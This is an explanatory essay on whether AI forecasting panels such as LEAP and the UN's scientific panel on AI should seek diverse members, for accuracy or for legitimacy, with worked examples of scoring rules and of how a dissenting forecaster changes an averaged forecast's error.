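# Legitimacy and accuracy as reasons for diversity on AI forecasting panels

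## What would make an AI forecasting panel diverse, accurate or legitimate?

An AI forecasting panel is a selected group of people who each give numerical forecasts about artificial intelligence, such as the year a capability will arrive or the probability of a disaster. The organisation running the panel publishes the members' forecasts side by side or combines them into one. Governments, companies and charities use such panels because they have to make decisions about AI now, often without a statistical record long enough to extrapolate from. One example is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since 2025. The United Nations has also set up a scientific panel on AI with a related advisory role. Much of the disagreement about who should sit on these bodies is over whether organisers should seek diversity in profession, country, background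 or outlook, and why.

Suppose a panel of five people who work on AI in the United States or Britain has money for a sixth member, and two people apply. One is a British forecaster who has answered several hundred public questions over four years and has been more accurate than any of the five. The other is a labour economist from Nairobi who has no scored forecasts. No current member comes from Africa or has studied work outside rich countries.

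An organiser could use either of two rationales to decide whether a panel should be diverse. Under the accuracy rationale, diversity is worth having only if it lowers scored forecast error, the gap between what the panel forecast and what happened. Under the legitimacy rationale, diversity is worth having because it will lead people to trust the panel or make the panel deserve their acceptance, even if its error does not fall.

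When the goal is accuracy, panel members should be chosen to reduce the panel's error, so the better individual forecaster is not always the better choice. A member who is often wrong can still improve the panel if she tends to err in a different direction from the other members.

Suppose, unrealistically, that the organiser could know in advance how large the panel's error would be with each candidate. If the error would be smaller with the economist, both rationales favour her. If it would be the same with either candidate, only the legitimacy rationale favours her. The rationales conflict only if the error would be larger with her than with the British forecaster. The organiser then has to decide how much extra error, if any, to accept for a gain in legitimacy.

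### Four kinds of diversity

A panel can be diverse in at least four ways: demographics (such as age, sex and ethnicity), profession or discipline, country, and worldview or method. Members who differ in worldview or method arrive at their forecasts differently. For example, one might extend a trend line, another might reason from how slowly earlier technologies spread, and a third might start from a theory of what current AI systems lack.

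One kind of diversity does not guarantee another. An organiser could recruit six people from six countries who all studied at the same two universities, read the same papers and extrapolate the same chart of computing power. Two men of the same age who work in neighbouring offices can make AI forecasts that differ by decades.

Even a single panellist can use a variety of methods, though they give only one forecast. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that "foxes", who draw on many theories and sources, consistently out-forecast "hedgehogs", who rely on a single theory, as Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin recount in the Institute for Progress' *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023).

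This matters because accuracy and legitimacy rely on different kinds of diversity. A member's nationality or sex can reduce a panel's error only if it brings something that changes the panel's numbers, such as a fact the others lack or a different way of reasoning. Outsiders mostly judge a panel by what they can see, and a list of members shows names, employers and countries but rarely methods. The economist from Nairobi would make the panel more diverse in nationality. Her effect on its diversity of worldview is unknown until somebody asks her how she thinks about AI, and it may be small if she trained on the same growth models as the others.

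### How a forecast gets its score

Scoring requires a question with a clear answer and a date. Here is one: will any company that mainly sells AI models report more than $200 billion in revenue for 2027? A member answers with a probability. Once the accounts are out, a scoring rule, which is a formula that grades a forecast against the outcome, turns that probability into a grade. One of the most common rules comes from meteorology. Weather forecasters had argued for more than half a century about how to measure the goodness of a forecast when Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, took up the problem. For a yes-or-no question, the Brier score in its usual modern form is

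Brier score = (p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better.

A member who says 70% on the revenue question scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if some company passes the mark and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if none does. A member who says 50% scores 0.25 either way. Bold forecasts score very badly when they are wrong, so a member who says 95% scores about 0.90 if no company passes the mark.

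The rule also rewards honesty. Suppose a member believes an event is 70% likely. If she reports 70%, she expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90% to sound decisive, her expected score worsens to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25.

The result of a single question is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, since a good forecaster who says 70% should expect the event not to happen three times in ten. Over many questions, one can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a member says 70% on twenty questions and fourteen of the events occur, she is perfectly calibrated on those twenty.

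At a conference session reported by the Harvard Kennedy School (2026), Tetlock said that good forecasting depends on both calibration and resolution, which is the ability to tell likelier events from less likely ones. Suppose a second member answers the same twenty questions. She says 90% on ten of them, of which nine happen, and 50% on the other ten, of which five happen. She is as well calibrated as the member who said 70% every time, but her average Brier score is better, at 0.17 against 0.21, because she identified which events were likelier.

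A panel's organiser combines the members' forecasts into a single forecast, called the aggregate, for example by taking their mean or median. The spread is how far apart the members' forecasts are, measured here as the difference between the highest and lowest. If the five current members answer the revenue question with 55%, 60%, 65%, 70% and 75%, the mean and median are both 65%, and the spread is 20 percentage points. Suppose the organiser then fills the sixth seat.

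| | Mean | Median | Spread | Brier score of the mean if "yes" | Brier score of the mean if "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five members | 65% | 65% | 20 points | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| With the British forecaster, who says 65% | 65% | 65% | 20 points | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| With the economist, who says 20% | 57.5% | 62.5% | 55 points | 0.18 | 0.33 |

The British forecaster changes nothing on this question, however good his record. The economist nearly triples the spread and lowers the mean, which makes the panel more accurate if the answer turns out to be "no" and less accurate if it turns out to be "yes". The organiser would therefore need to see many questions resolve to learn how she affects accuracy. Spread is an even weaker guide to accuracy, because six members who all say 65% have no spread and can still all be wrong.

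Leech and Yagudin, who run a research consultancy, reviewed comparisons of skilled amateurs with experts, which bear on how much the British forecaster's record should count. They were less impressed than they had expected to be. A widely repeated claim is that the best amateurs beat American intelligence analysts by 30%. Leech and Yagudin found that the underlying study had combined the amateurs' forecasts by a better method than the analysts'. On a fair comparison, the advantage was about 10% and not statistically significant. In another project, on 217 questions about infectious disease, experienced forecasters did 3% better than the average expert, and experts who also had forecasting experience did best. Yagudin co-leads a forecasting group, so he had no commercial motive to shrink these figures.

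Their better argument for track records is that a forecaster's scores are public and take seconds to check, while organisers usually have to guess an expert's skill at prediction from degrees and job titles. So even where the best expert would beat the best forecaster, organisers often have to choose between the best forecaster and an expert of unknown, probably average, ability.

That applies to the economist, but having no record is different from having a bad one, and most experts have none. Tetlock remarked at the Harvard session that eminent people have little incentive to give explicit numbers, because the best they can do is tie and they lose status if they are wrong. Instead they say "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80%. A rule that admits only people with long scored records would therefore exclude most specialists, along with most of the world, often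 more for lack of habit or opportunity than for lack of skill.

### Acceptance and deserved acceptance

"Legitimate" has a descriptive and a normative sense, which are often confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces the descriptive sense to the sociologist Max Weber, for whom a regime is legitimate if the people under it believe in its authority. In the normative sense, power or authority is legitimate if it meets some standard of justification. For a forecasting panel, perceived legitimacy is the degree to which people accept it as a proper source of advice, and normative legitimacy is the degree to which it deserves that acceptance. A panel could have much of one and little of the other, for example if its members are famous but forecast badly, or if it is careful but unknown.

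These concepts were developed for states, which coerce people, and may not all apply to a panel, which only advises. Joseph Raz's account carries over rather well. Raz, a philosopher, held that an authority is justified if people who follow its directives act more in line with the reasons they already have than they would by relying on their own judgement. Applied to advice, this means a panel deserves deference because deferring to it improves people's decisions, which comes close to the accuracy rationale. Other philosophers tie legitimacy partly or wholly to fair procedure, and on such a view a panel could forecast superbly and still fall short of legitimacy. David Beetham's position falls between Weber's and the purely normative ones. He holds that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of the beliefs of the people subject to it, so what those people think matters but doesn't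 settle whether the power is legitimate.

Surveys and experiments can measure whether people trust a panel and consider it legitimate, but they cannot by themselves show that the panel is reliable or deserves to be considered legitimate.

### Credibility, salience and legitimacy

The best-known framework for what makes audiences use expert advice comes from environmental research. In *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002), Cash, Clark and colleagues studied how scientific information reaches decision makers in water management, El Niño forecasting, agriculture and fisheries. Their central claim, published in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), is that information needs three attributes. It is salient if it is relevant to a choice somebody faces, credible if that person regards it as scientifically plausible and technically adequate, and legitimate if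 the person sees the process behind it as unbiased and fair, with due regard for the values and concerns of different parties.

All three are judgements by an audience, so "credibility" here is different from accuracy, and "legitimacy" means only perceived legitimacy. Audiences often cannot check the science, so they judge credibility by the process, the participants and the reputation of the organisations involved. A low Brier score helps once people have seen enough outcomes to ask whether the forecasters were right, which may not happen until the 2040s for a panel that forecasts that decade.

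Cash and colleagues argue that advice tends to have no influence if it falls below a threshold on any one of the three attributes, however well it does on the other two. The Global Biodiversity Assessment failed on salience because it answered questions that the governments it was meant for had little interest in, and they largely ignored it. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the organisers prioritised credibility, through peer review and strict vetting of participants, and participants from developing countries began to object to the lack of scientists and perspectives from their countries.

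The closest parallel to an AI panel in Cash and Belloy's *Salience, Credibility and Legitimacy in a Rapidly Shifting World* (2020) is a pair of climate forecasting systems. The Pacific ENSO Applications Center, which American agencies and the universities of Hawaii and Guam founded in 1994, forecasts the effects of El Niño for particular islands. Local managers supply data and say what they need to know, and they regard the process as legitimate because all the main parties take part. In southern Africa, a research institute at Columbia University in New York tried to fill a similar role but struggled as a foreign institution. The comparison seems to support the idea that representation gets forecasts used, but it cannot isolate that effect, because southern African farmers also received forecasts late, did not know how to interpret them and may have lacked the means to act on them. Cash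 and Belloy call their later support for the model tentative.

The economist from Nairobi might also deserve the seat for reasons of salience, which neither rationale quite covers, because she might change which questions the panel asks. A forecast of call-centre jobs would be much more useful to a labour ministry in Kenya than one of AI companies' revenue. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, made a related point at the Harvard session when he urged researchers to start from questions that policymakers care about. Policymakers may also want explanations more than numbers. Leech and Yagudin quote the forecaster Michael Story as saying that Dominic Cummings, then the British prime minister's chief adviser, found explanations of how the virus would spread among the most useful material he received during the pandemic.

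Since the attributes are audiences' judgements, different audiences may judge the same panel differently. Cash and colleagues describe a state geological survey in the American Great Plains whose work state officials would trust because it employs the best geologists and goes through peer review. Local landowners would dismiss the survey's work because it does not know conditions on their land. AI panels face a similar division. A minister may want a small group of recognised experts whom she can defend if the forecast is wrong. A legislature may want members whom each party accepts, and a national public may care most that nobody on the panel works for an AI company. Governments abroad may look first for their own nationals, or at least for members whom the US government did not pick.

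No six people will satisfy every audience, and adding members to please one audience can alienate another. Cash and colleagues found that wider participation sometimes raises credibility, because newcomers supply missing knowledge, and sometimes lowers it, because the science starts to look political. Appointing the economist could do both. A ministry in Nairobi might take the panel more seriously, while an official in London who knows only that the panel passed over a candidate with better scores might take it less seriously.

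## How do existing panels choose their members, and for what stated reasons?

The Forecasting Research Institute sought prominent experts for LEAP "whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult" about AI's capabilities and impact (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Policymakers already consult such experts, usually a few at a time and for opinions in words, whereas LEAP asks hundreds of them for numerical forecasts on five or six questions a month. The institute plans to continue the panel for at least three years.

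This reason concerns whether policymakers will listen, so it is closer to the legitimacy rationale than to the accuracy rationale. It concerns perceived legitimacy in particular, because ministers are more likely to accept a survey of people whose advice they would have sought anyway. It doesn't imply that the people policymakers consult most are the best forecasters, or that they have a better claim to be heard than anyone else. Ministers may consult people because they are often right, because they are famous, or because they work nearby.

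### How the institute found LEAP's members

Most earlier surveys of AI experts polled authors from machine-learning and computer-science conferences. Murphy and colleagues wanted a wider range of opinion and expertise. They also wanted to compare the forecasts of different professions and, eventually, their accuracy. They recruited 339 experts from four communities and added two other groups, whose forecasts they report separately.

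| Group | Number | Main ways the institute found them |
|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | 76 | The most-cited AI authors, with a separate list for people early or midway in their careers; lead authors of the best-reviewed papers at two large machine-learning conferences |
| AI industry staff | 76 | Contributors to models from leading AI labs; technical staff at AI companies that have raised at least $500 million |
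| Economists | 68 | The most-cited authors on AI, technology and growth; a standing panel of prominent US economists; later, people who attended conferences on the economics of AI |
| AI policy experts | 119 | Research staff at 62 think tanks, or AI programmes within think tanks |
| Superforecasters | 60 | A list of very accurate forecasters kept by Good Judgment Inc., a forecasting company |
| Members of the public | 1,400 | Mostly engaged participants in the institute's earlier online studies |

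The expert numbers are based on where people work now, so a researcher whom the institute found through a citation list but who has since joined an AI lab counts as industry staff.

For academics, most of these routes depend on recognition by other academics. The economist from Nairobi would need at least 400 citations, or a post at one of the world's top 50 economics institutions, to be selected from the citation lists. People found through conferences had to meet the same requirement, and the conferences had to be in the United States or online.

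The stated purpose fits the think tanks and companies better than the individuals chosen from them. The institute picked five researchers at random from each think tank, and also picked at random from the technical staff of the well-funded companies. A policymaker might well consult RAND, the American research organisation, but would be unlikely to consult a randomly chosen RAND researcher. However, random selection brings in people who have no public reputation to protect. The list of think tanks also adds some diversity of worldview without the institute having to ask for it, because it includes RAND, Brookings, the AI Now Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Abundance Institute, which want very different things from AI policy.

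Only one of LEAP's recruitment methods is directly aimed at finding disagreement. The institute asked people it had invited to suggest two others they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with, with room for more names. This led to 172 further invitations. The people added this way still had to meet another group's requirements or have more than 1,000 citations (300 for doctoral students and other postgraduate researchers). The method can therefore find dissenters whom their colleagues already know and cite, but it will probably miss those who work outside their colleagues' circles.

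The superforecasters are the only members the institute chose for past accuracy. Most of them finished in the top 2% in at least one year of a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. The others did very well on a public forecasting website run by Good Judgment Inc. The institute invited 67, and 60 took part. Despite his record on several hundred questions, the British forecaster in the earlier example could get a place here only if the company had added him to its list.

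For the public sample, the institute considered traits that it ignored when choosing experts, such as income and political party. It recruited extra Republicans over 50 and people whose education ended with high school, and it weights the answers to match the US population. The public sample is on LEAP so that researchers can compare its expectations with the experts'. The institute does not present it as a source of advice about what AI will do.

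The institute avoids much of the problem of the sixth seat by reporting each group's forecasts separately. Adding 1,400 members of the public does not change the experts' median, and a reader who trusts only superforecasters can look at their forecasts alone. An organiser who wants to publish a single number cannot avoid the problem this way.

### What LEAP's experts represent

Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that "representative" is a contested word and use it narrowly for their experts. They first drew up a sampling frame, a list of people who might be invited. They believe this frame closely matches the groups that policymakers are most inclined to consult. They then weighted the answers so that the participants would resemble the frame in characteristics such as age, gender, continent and education. LEAP's experts are therefore representative only of the frame, and only in the characteristics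 that the institute measured.

The frame is 78% male. Sixty per cent of its members are in North America, 23% in Europe and 14% in Asia, which leaves 3% for Africa, Latin America and everywhere else. Weighting corrects for invited people who decline, but not for people the institute never listed. If economists in Africa and Latin America had accepted in unusually large numbers, the weights would even have reduced their influence, to bring their regions' share back towards 3%.

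The frame suits a reader who wants to know what experts around Washington, London and San Francisco expect, but it would mislead one who took LEAP's median for the view of the world's experts. It also seems to reflect only some policymakers' choice of experts, since a labour ministry in Kenya would probably consult different economists. And if governments have been consulting too narrow a group, a panel based on their choices will be too narrow in the same way.

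*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a panel with a similar geography to LEAP's. It is a Delphi study, a kind of survey in which experts give their judgements over several rounds. Its 272 experts had a background in AI risk, and nearly all had worked on the subject for at least two years. Among the 211 whose region is reported, 167 came from North America or Europe and two from Africa. Men made up 68%, somewhat less than in LEAP's frame. Two panels are limited evidence, but the similarity suggests that selecting people by their publications or their jobs in the field produces roughly this regional mix, whatever the organiser intends.

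### Where accuracy comes into LEAP

Accuracy affects LEAP's members mainly after they join. The institute pays experts $2,000 and superforecasters $1,000 for a full year of surveys, plus prizes for accurate forecasts. It scores probabilities with the Brier score, but it needs a different rule for the many questions on which members forecast a range for a quantity, such as the share of work hours in which people will use generative AI.

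Take a member's 25th percentile, the value that she thinks the outcome has a one-in-four chance of falling below. If q is her stated value and y is the outcome, her penalty is

0.75 × (q − y) if the outcome is below q

0.25 × (y − q) if the outcome is above q

Suppose she says 10%. She loses 0.75 × 4 = 3 points if the outcome is 6%, but only 0.25 × 4 = 1 point if it is 14%, which is just as far away. Because the penalty for an overestimate is three times the penalty for an underestimate of the same size, she does best on average by reporting the 25th percentile she actually believes, which is the value she thinks is three times as likely to be too low as too high.

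Murphy and colleagues note that the rule rewards honest forecasts only if the money rises in proportion to the score. If a large prize goes to the few best performers, a member may do better by exaggerating, because a forecast close to everyone else's is unlikely to win.

The prizes encourage members to try hard and say what they think, but they do not determine who sits on the panel. They could affect whom policymakers listen to later. The institute intends to use the scores to find its most accurate members and see how their views differ from the rest. In effect, it recruits members largely for legitimacy and sorts them by accuracy once outcomes are known. This order seems reasonable when most experts have no track record to check, but it helps less with forecasts for 2040 unless people who do well on short-run questions also do well on long-run ones.

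Membership can also affect what counts as accurate. Where no good outside data exist, the Forecasting Research Institute plans to ask LEAP panellists for their best estimate of the true value on the closing date and to score the earlier forecasts against that. In one question, panellists forecast what share of the panel will say, at the end of 2030, that AI progress best matches a slow, moderate or rapid scenario. The correct answer could therefore depend on who is on the panel. After readers complained about how *Introducing LEAP* presented a forecast framed this way, the institute revised its wording.

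### How the United Nations chose its panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts and writes an annual report. Its members do not have to give probabilities, so they cannot be given a Brier score, and the closest thing to accuracy is whether they describe the evidence correctly. Although it is not a forecasting panel, it is a useful comparison because its organisers had to choose members for a body that would advise governments about AI, and they did so openly.

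The UN General Assembly created its panel on artificial intelligence by resolution in 2025. Secretary-General António Guterres said at a press conference that an open call had drawn more than 2,600 applications, and that he was proposing 40 of the applicants, with expertise in fields such as machine learning, public health, cybersecurity, childhood development and human rights. Two UN agencies and the UN's office for digital technology had reviewed the candidates. In the UN statement *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, Guterres described the group as "geographically diverse and gender-balanced".

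The panel's membership looks very different from LEAP's. AP (2026) counted two Americans and two Chinese among the 40 members. Most members are AI experts, but one of the two co-chairs, Maria Ressa, is a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

Guterres gave several reasons for this breadth. He said that no country can see the full picture alone, which is a claim about knowledge and would fall under the accuracy rationale if the panel made forecasts. He also said that the panel would let all states engage "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity, which is a claim about fairness and so about normative legitimacy. At the panel's first meeting, he said that the understanding of AI needs to be unbiased and trusted. A panel could succeed at any one of these and fail at the others. For instance, delegates from small countries might feel fairly treated by a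 panel whose report the US government ignores.

### The vote on the members

The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members as a single list on 12 February 2026, in a recorded vote requested by the United States. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

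The American delegation objected mainly to the panel's existence, which it called a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. According to AP, it also said that the UN had chosen the members in a "non-transparent way" and that authoritarian regimes might influence international bodies of this kind. A clearer selection process might have answered the complaint about transparency, but the objection to the mandate would have applied whichever 40 people the UN chose.

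Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one member, Andrei Neznamov, a Russian specialist in AI regulation and ethics. Its delegate said he had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a large state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest. His appointment made the panel more geographically diverse but lowered its standing with one of the governments it was meant to advise.

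Other delegations disagreed more quietly about what would make the panel legitimate. Cyprus, speaking for the European Union and others, said that scientific excellence and independence would be essential to its legitimacy. Uruguay, speaking for a large bloc of developing countries and China, called for developing countries to be fairly included in decisions about AI, and China wanted the panel's work to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. The British delegate came closest to combining these views, listing independence, rigour, integrity and the ability to reflect diverse perspectives. He also urged the members to publish their procedures, including those for handling differences of opinion.

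### Independence from governments and from companies

Governments had already argued about their own role when they negotiated the panel's founding resolution. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, published in June 2026. The developing countries wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the panel's administration, and more say in nominating experts. Global North countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke presents both sides' arguments, though he worked for the developing countries.

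The argument for involving governments draws on the experience of bodies such as the IPCC. Governments help to set the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries, which makes it harder for them to dismiss the results. Nomination also matters to countries with few highly cited researchers, which would tend to lose an open competition judged on credentials. But governments can also use their access to delay or soften findings they dislike. Oweke says that approving IPCC reports has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. An IPCC cycle also takes six or seven years, which is far too long for a yearly report on AI.

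The panel's designers mostly adopted the Global North's position. Members serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments. The distinction is less clear in practice, since the UN's own summary of the February debate refers to the Russian member as the expert whom Russia had nominated.

The International AI Safety Report, a separate assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives governments a more formal role. About 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated a member of its advisory panel, while Bengio and the writers keep control of the text. Each participating government therefore has a panel member it chose and can contact, which countries outside the group lack. A member may have been nominated because a ministry trusts her, which doesn't make her the country's best scientist or mean that she shares its public's concerns.

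Governments agreed much more readily that technology companies should not influence the UN panel. Oweke doubts that the UN can prevent it, because four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology firms. LEAP's organisers treated the same kind of employment as a qualification. Of their 339 experts, 76 work in industry, including 20 at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Both choices make sense. Someone building the next model may know facts that improve a forecast, and a badly biased forecast will eventually lower her score. A panel that writes assessments isn't scored in this way, so its readers have more reason to ask who pays its members.

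In March, before most of these criticisms appeared, Guterres (2026) told the members in *AI panel races against time* that they would work independently of any government, company or institution, including the UN, and that conflict-of-interest safeguards would help to keep their advice impartial and trusted. Members who serve in a personal capacity formally speak only for themselves, but they may still rely on an employer, so their independence depends heavily on the safeguards. Oweke points out that the founding resolution did not say how the panel's rules should be written. Governments had also wanted to limit the UN to administrative support. Guterres gave the job of coordinating the panel's secretariat to his own special envoy for technology, Amandeep Gill.

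### The first report and the problem of consensus

The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the Assembly appointed it. According to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to child safety. The panel also described a dilemma that is a large part of why forecasting panels exist: good AI policy depends on evidence, yet governments that wait for conclusive evidence may miss their chance to use it.

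In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the definition of AI in the panel's report, a consensus of its 40 experts, avoids mentioning the people who design and train AI systems. He thinks the panel took a political position by trying to be neutral, because governments that borrow the definition will find it harder to see whom to hold responsible. He concedes that the report elsewhere identifies design and deployment decisions as the main drivers of harm.

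His evidence is the wording of a definition, which does not show that a diverse membership caused the problem. The panel adapted earlier language from the OECD and the EU's AI Act, so part of the blandness may be inherited. The co-chairs, Bengio and Ressa, were not bland when they spoke for themselves. In the press release, Bengio said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, and Ressa said that the forces driving AI forward are not the ones that will deliver its benefits.

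Salvaggio's complaint does point to a drawback of writing by consensus. If 40 people have to agree on a sentence, a reader cannot tell whether they all held the same view at the start or settled on words that none of them minded. Even if the organisers worked hard to recruit members who disagree, the drafting can hide that disagreement. LEAP avoids this by publishing the distribution of its members' forecasts, although this approach would not help a panel define AI.

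Governments divided much more sharply in November 2026 over a Russian draft resolution supporting the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the UN meeting that the panel's reports are meant to inform. *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a General Assembly committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over objections from the United States and the European Union. *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (72news.ru, 2026) gives 42 abstentions, and lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors and Brazil, India and China among the supporters. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

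European governments had supported the panel in February, and a vote against a Russian text is not a vote against the panel. But having Russia and North Korea as its sponsors can't help the panel's reputation in Washington or Brussels, and the members did nothing to cause that. Even by selecting members carefully, an organiser has only limited control over how legitimate a panel seems.

### Who is still missing

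Of the two candidates for the sixth seat, the British forecaster would probably have a better chance of joining LEAP, and the economist a better chance of joining the UN panel. LEAP has a place for people with his kind of record and might never come across her. The UN panel's open call would have let her apply from Nairobi, and her country and discipline would have counted in her favour. A good Brier score would have done little to help him there.

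Some people, such as a call-centre worker in Manila, would struggle to join either LEAP or the UN panel. She may know a good deal about how AI is affecting her job, but she has no citations or scored forecasts. LEAP's public sample includes people without credentials, but it represents the US population. The UN panel draws members from many more countries, but they are specialists, so its work would reflect her experience only if a researcher had studied workers like her.

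LEAP's organisers recruited by profession and reputation, and Guterres stressed discipline, region and gender. Neither body set out to balance its members' expectations about AI. Apart from LEAP's request for the names of people who would disagree, the stated reasons for selection don't mention how fast a candidate thinks AI will advance or how she reached that view.

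## When does adding a forecaster who thinks differently reduce error?

Whether balancing members' expectations would improve a panel's forecasts depends on how the members' errors combine. For a panel that averages its forecasts, algebra gives the exact condition under which a newcomer lowers the error. But to apply that condition, an organiser needs some idea of how the newcomer's errors relate to everyone else's, and that requires evidence from real groups.

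### The error of an average

Suppose three members forecast the percentage of working hours in which Americans will use generative AI in 2030. They say 20, 30 and 40, so the mean is 30. Write f for a member's forecast, m for the mean and t for the true value. Each member's error is the sum of her distance from the mean and the mean's distance from the truth:

f − t = (f − m) + (m − t)

Squaring both sides gives

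(f − t)² = (f − m)² + 2(f − m)(m − t) + (m − t)²

Now average this over the three members. The middle term drops out, because m − t is the same for everyone and the distances above and below the mean cancel. The average of (f − m)² is the variance of the forecasts, so

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the members − variance of their forecasts

The identity holds for any number of members, and for the Brier score too, where t is 1 or 0. Since a variance cannot be negative, the mean always does at least as well as the members on average. But it can do worse than the best member. If the truth is 20, the member who said 20 is right and the mean misses by 10.

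A fourth member now joins and says 70, which raises the mean to 40.

| Truth | Forecasts | Average squared error of members | Variance | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20, 30, 40 | 967 | 67 | 900 |
| 60 | 20, 30, 40, 70 | 750 | 350 | 400 |
| 20 | 20, 30, 40 | 167 | 67 | 100 |
| 20 | 20, 30, 40, 70 | 750 | 350 | 400 |

Whatever the truth is, adding the newcomer widens the spread of forecasts from 20 points to 50 and raises their variance from 67 to 350. If the truth is 60, she is closer to it than any of her colleagues, so the members' average squared error falls even though the variance rises. If the truth is 20, she is so far off that the average squared error rises by 583, about twice the increase in variance, and the mean forecast becomes less accurate.

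Greater spread therefore doesn't by itself show that a panel is more accurate. The identity subtracts variance, but a forecast that adds variance usually changes the average squared error too. Scott Page, a social scientist at the University of Michigan who has championed the identity, overlooked this in a lecture, according to *Fatal Errors and Misuse of Mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023). Page said that for a crowd to be badly wrong, its members must be like-minded as well as mistaken. Romaniega replies that their average squared error only has to be much larger than their variance, which can itself be large. In his example with two forecasters, the variance more than triples and the squared error of the mean grows more than fortyfold.

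Page rightly wrote in *The Diversity Bonus* that choosing the three people who differ most makes even less sense than choosing the three most accurate, because a group with very high variance must also have a high average error. Otherwise the identity would give the mean a negative squared error, which is impossible.

### When a newcomer helps

An organiser can apply the identity only after the truth is known, so when choosing a member they have to think about errors over many future questions.

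Suppose a panel has N members whose forecasts all count equally, which is the simplest arrangement though not the only one. On a given question, let e be the error of the panel's mean and d the newcomer's error, each positive if the forecast is too high. When she joins, the error of the mean becomes

(N × e + d) / (N + 1)

Whether she helps depends on three averages over many questions:

- V is the average of e², the mean squared error of the existing panel's mean.
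- S is the average of d², the newcomer's own mean squared error.
- C is the average of e × d. It is positive if she tends to be too high when the panel is too high, and negative if she tends to err the other way.

Squaring the new error and averaging gives

new mean squared error = (N²V + 2NC + S) / (N + 1)²

She reduces the error if this is less than V. Multiplying both sides by (N + 1)², which is N² + 2N + 1, and cancelling N²V leaves

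S + 2NC < (2N + 1)V

Take ten members who are right on average but typically miss by about 10 percentage points, so that each has an error variance of 100. Suppose the errors of any two of them have a correlation of 0.6, perhaps because they read the same papers and extrapolate the same charts. Then

V = (100 / 10) × (1 + 9 × 0.6) = 64

If their errors were independent, V would be 10. Most of the remaining error is shared, which averaging cannot remove, so even a thousand such members would leave V just above 60.

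In an example with invented numbers, the British forecaster and the economist from Nairobi are candidates for an eleventh seat on the panel. He typically misses by 8 points, which is better than anyone already on it, but he thinks much as the current members do. She typically misses by 20 points.

| Eleventh member | S | Correlation with each member | C | New mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
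| Someone just like the ten | 100 | 0.6 | 60 | 63.6 |
| The British forecaster | 64 | 0.6 | 48 | 61.4 |
| The economist, if her errors are independent | 400 | 0 | 0 | 56.2 |
| The economist, if she shares some of the panel's error | 400 | 0.3 | 60 | 66.1 |
| The economist, if she tends to err the other way | 400 | −0.2 | −40 | 49.6 |

If the economist's errors are independent of the other members', she lowers the panel's squared error to about 56, even though her own, 400, is four times a typical member's and more than six times the British forecaster's. She easily meets the condition, since 400 is far below 21 × 64 = 1,344. But she improves the panel only if her correlation with each member is below about 0.24, and she is a better choice than the British forecaster only if the correlation is below about 0.16.

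The accuracy case for adding her therefore depends on a correlation that nobody knows, because she has no track record. Even after 70 resolved questions, the margin of error on a correlation near zero would be about ±0.24. It would be wider if the questions' outcomes were correlated, as they probably are for questions about AI progress.

An organiser can learn something sooner by asking a candidate for trial forecasts. Let D be the average squared gap between her forecasts and the panel's mean. D equals S + V − 2C, and substituting this into the condition turns it into

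S < V + D × N / (N + 1)

The further a newcomer's forecast is from the panel's mean, the larger her own error can be before adding her makes the panel less accurate. In the example with three members, the newcomer who said 70 was 40 points from the mean, so D is 1,600 and the allowance for her disagreement is 1,200. If the truth is 60, her squared error is 100, below the limit of 2,100, so adding her reduces the panel's error. If the truth is 20, her squared error is 2,500, above the limit of 1,300, so adding her increases it. The organiser can measure D straight away but has to wait for outcomes to measure S.

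Someone who copied the panel's mean and added random noise would also disagree with the panel and widen its spread. Her C would equal V and her S would exceed V, so adding her would always raise the expected error. A newcomer helps most when the panel's members all err in one direction and she errs in the other. If the ten members were always 8 points too low and she were always 20 points too high, adding her would reduce the squared error of the panel's mean from 64 to about 30.

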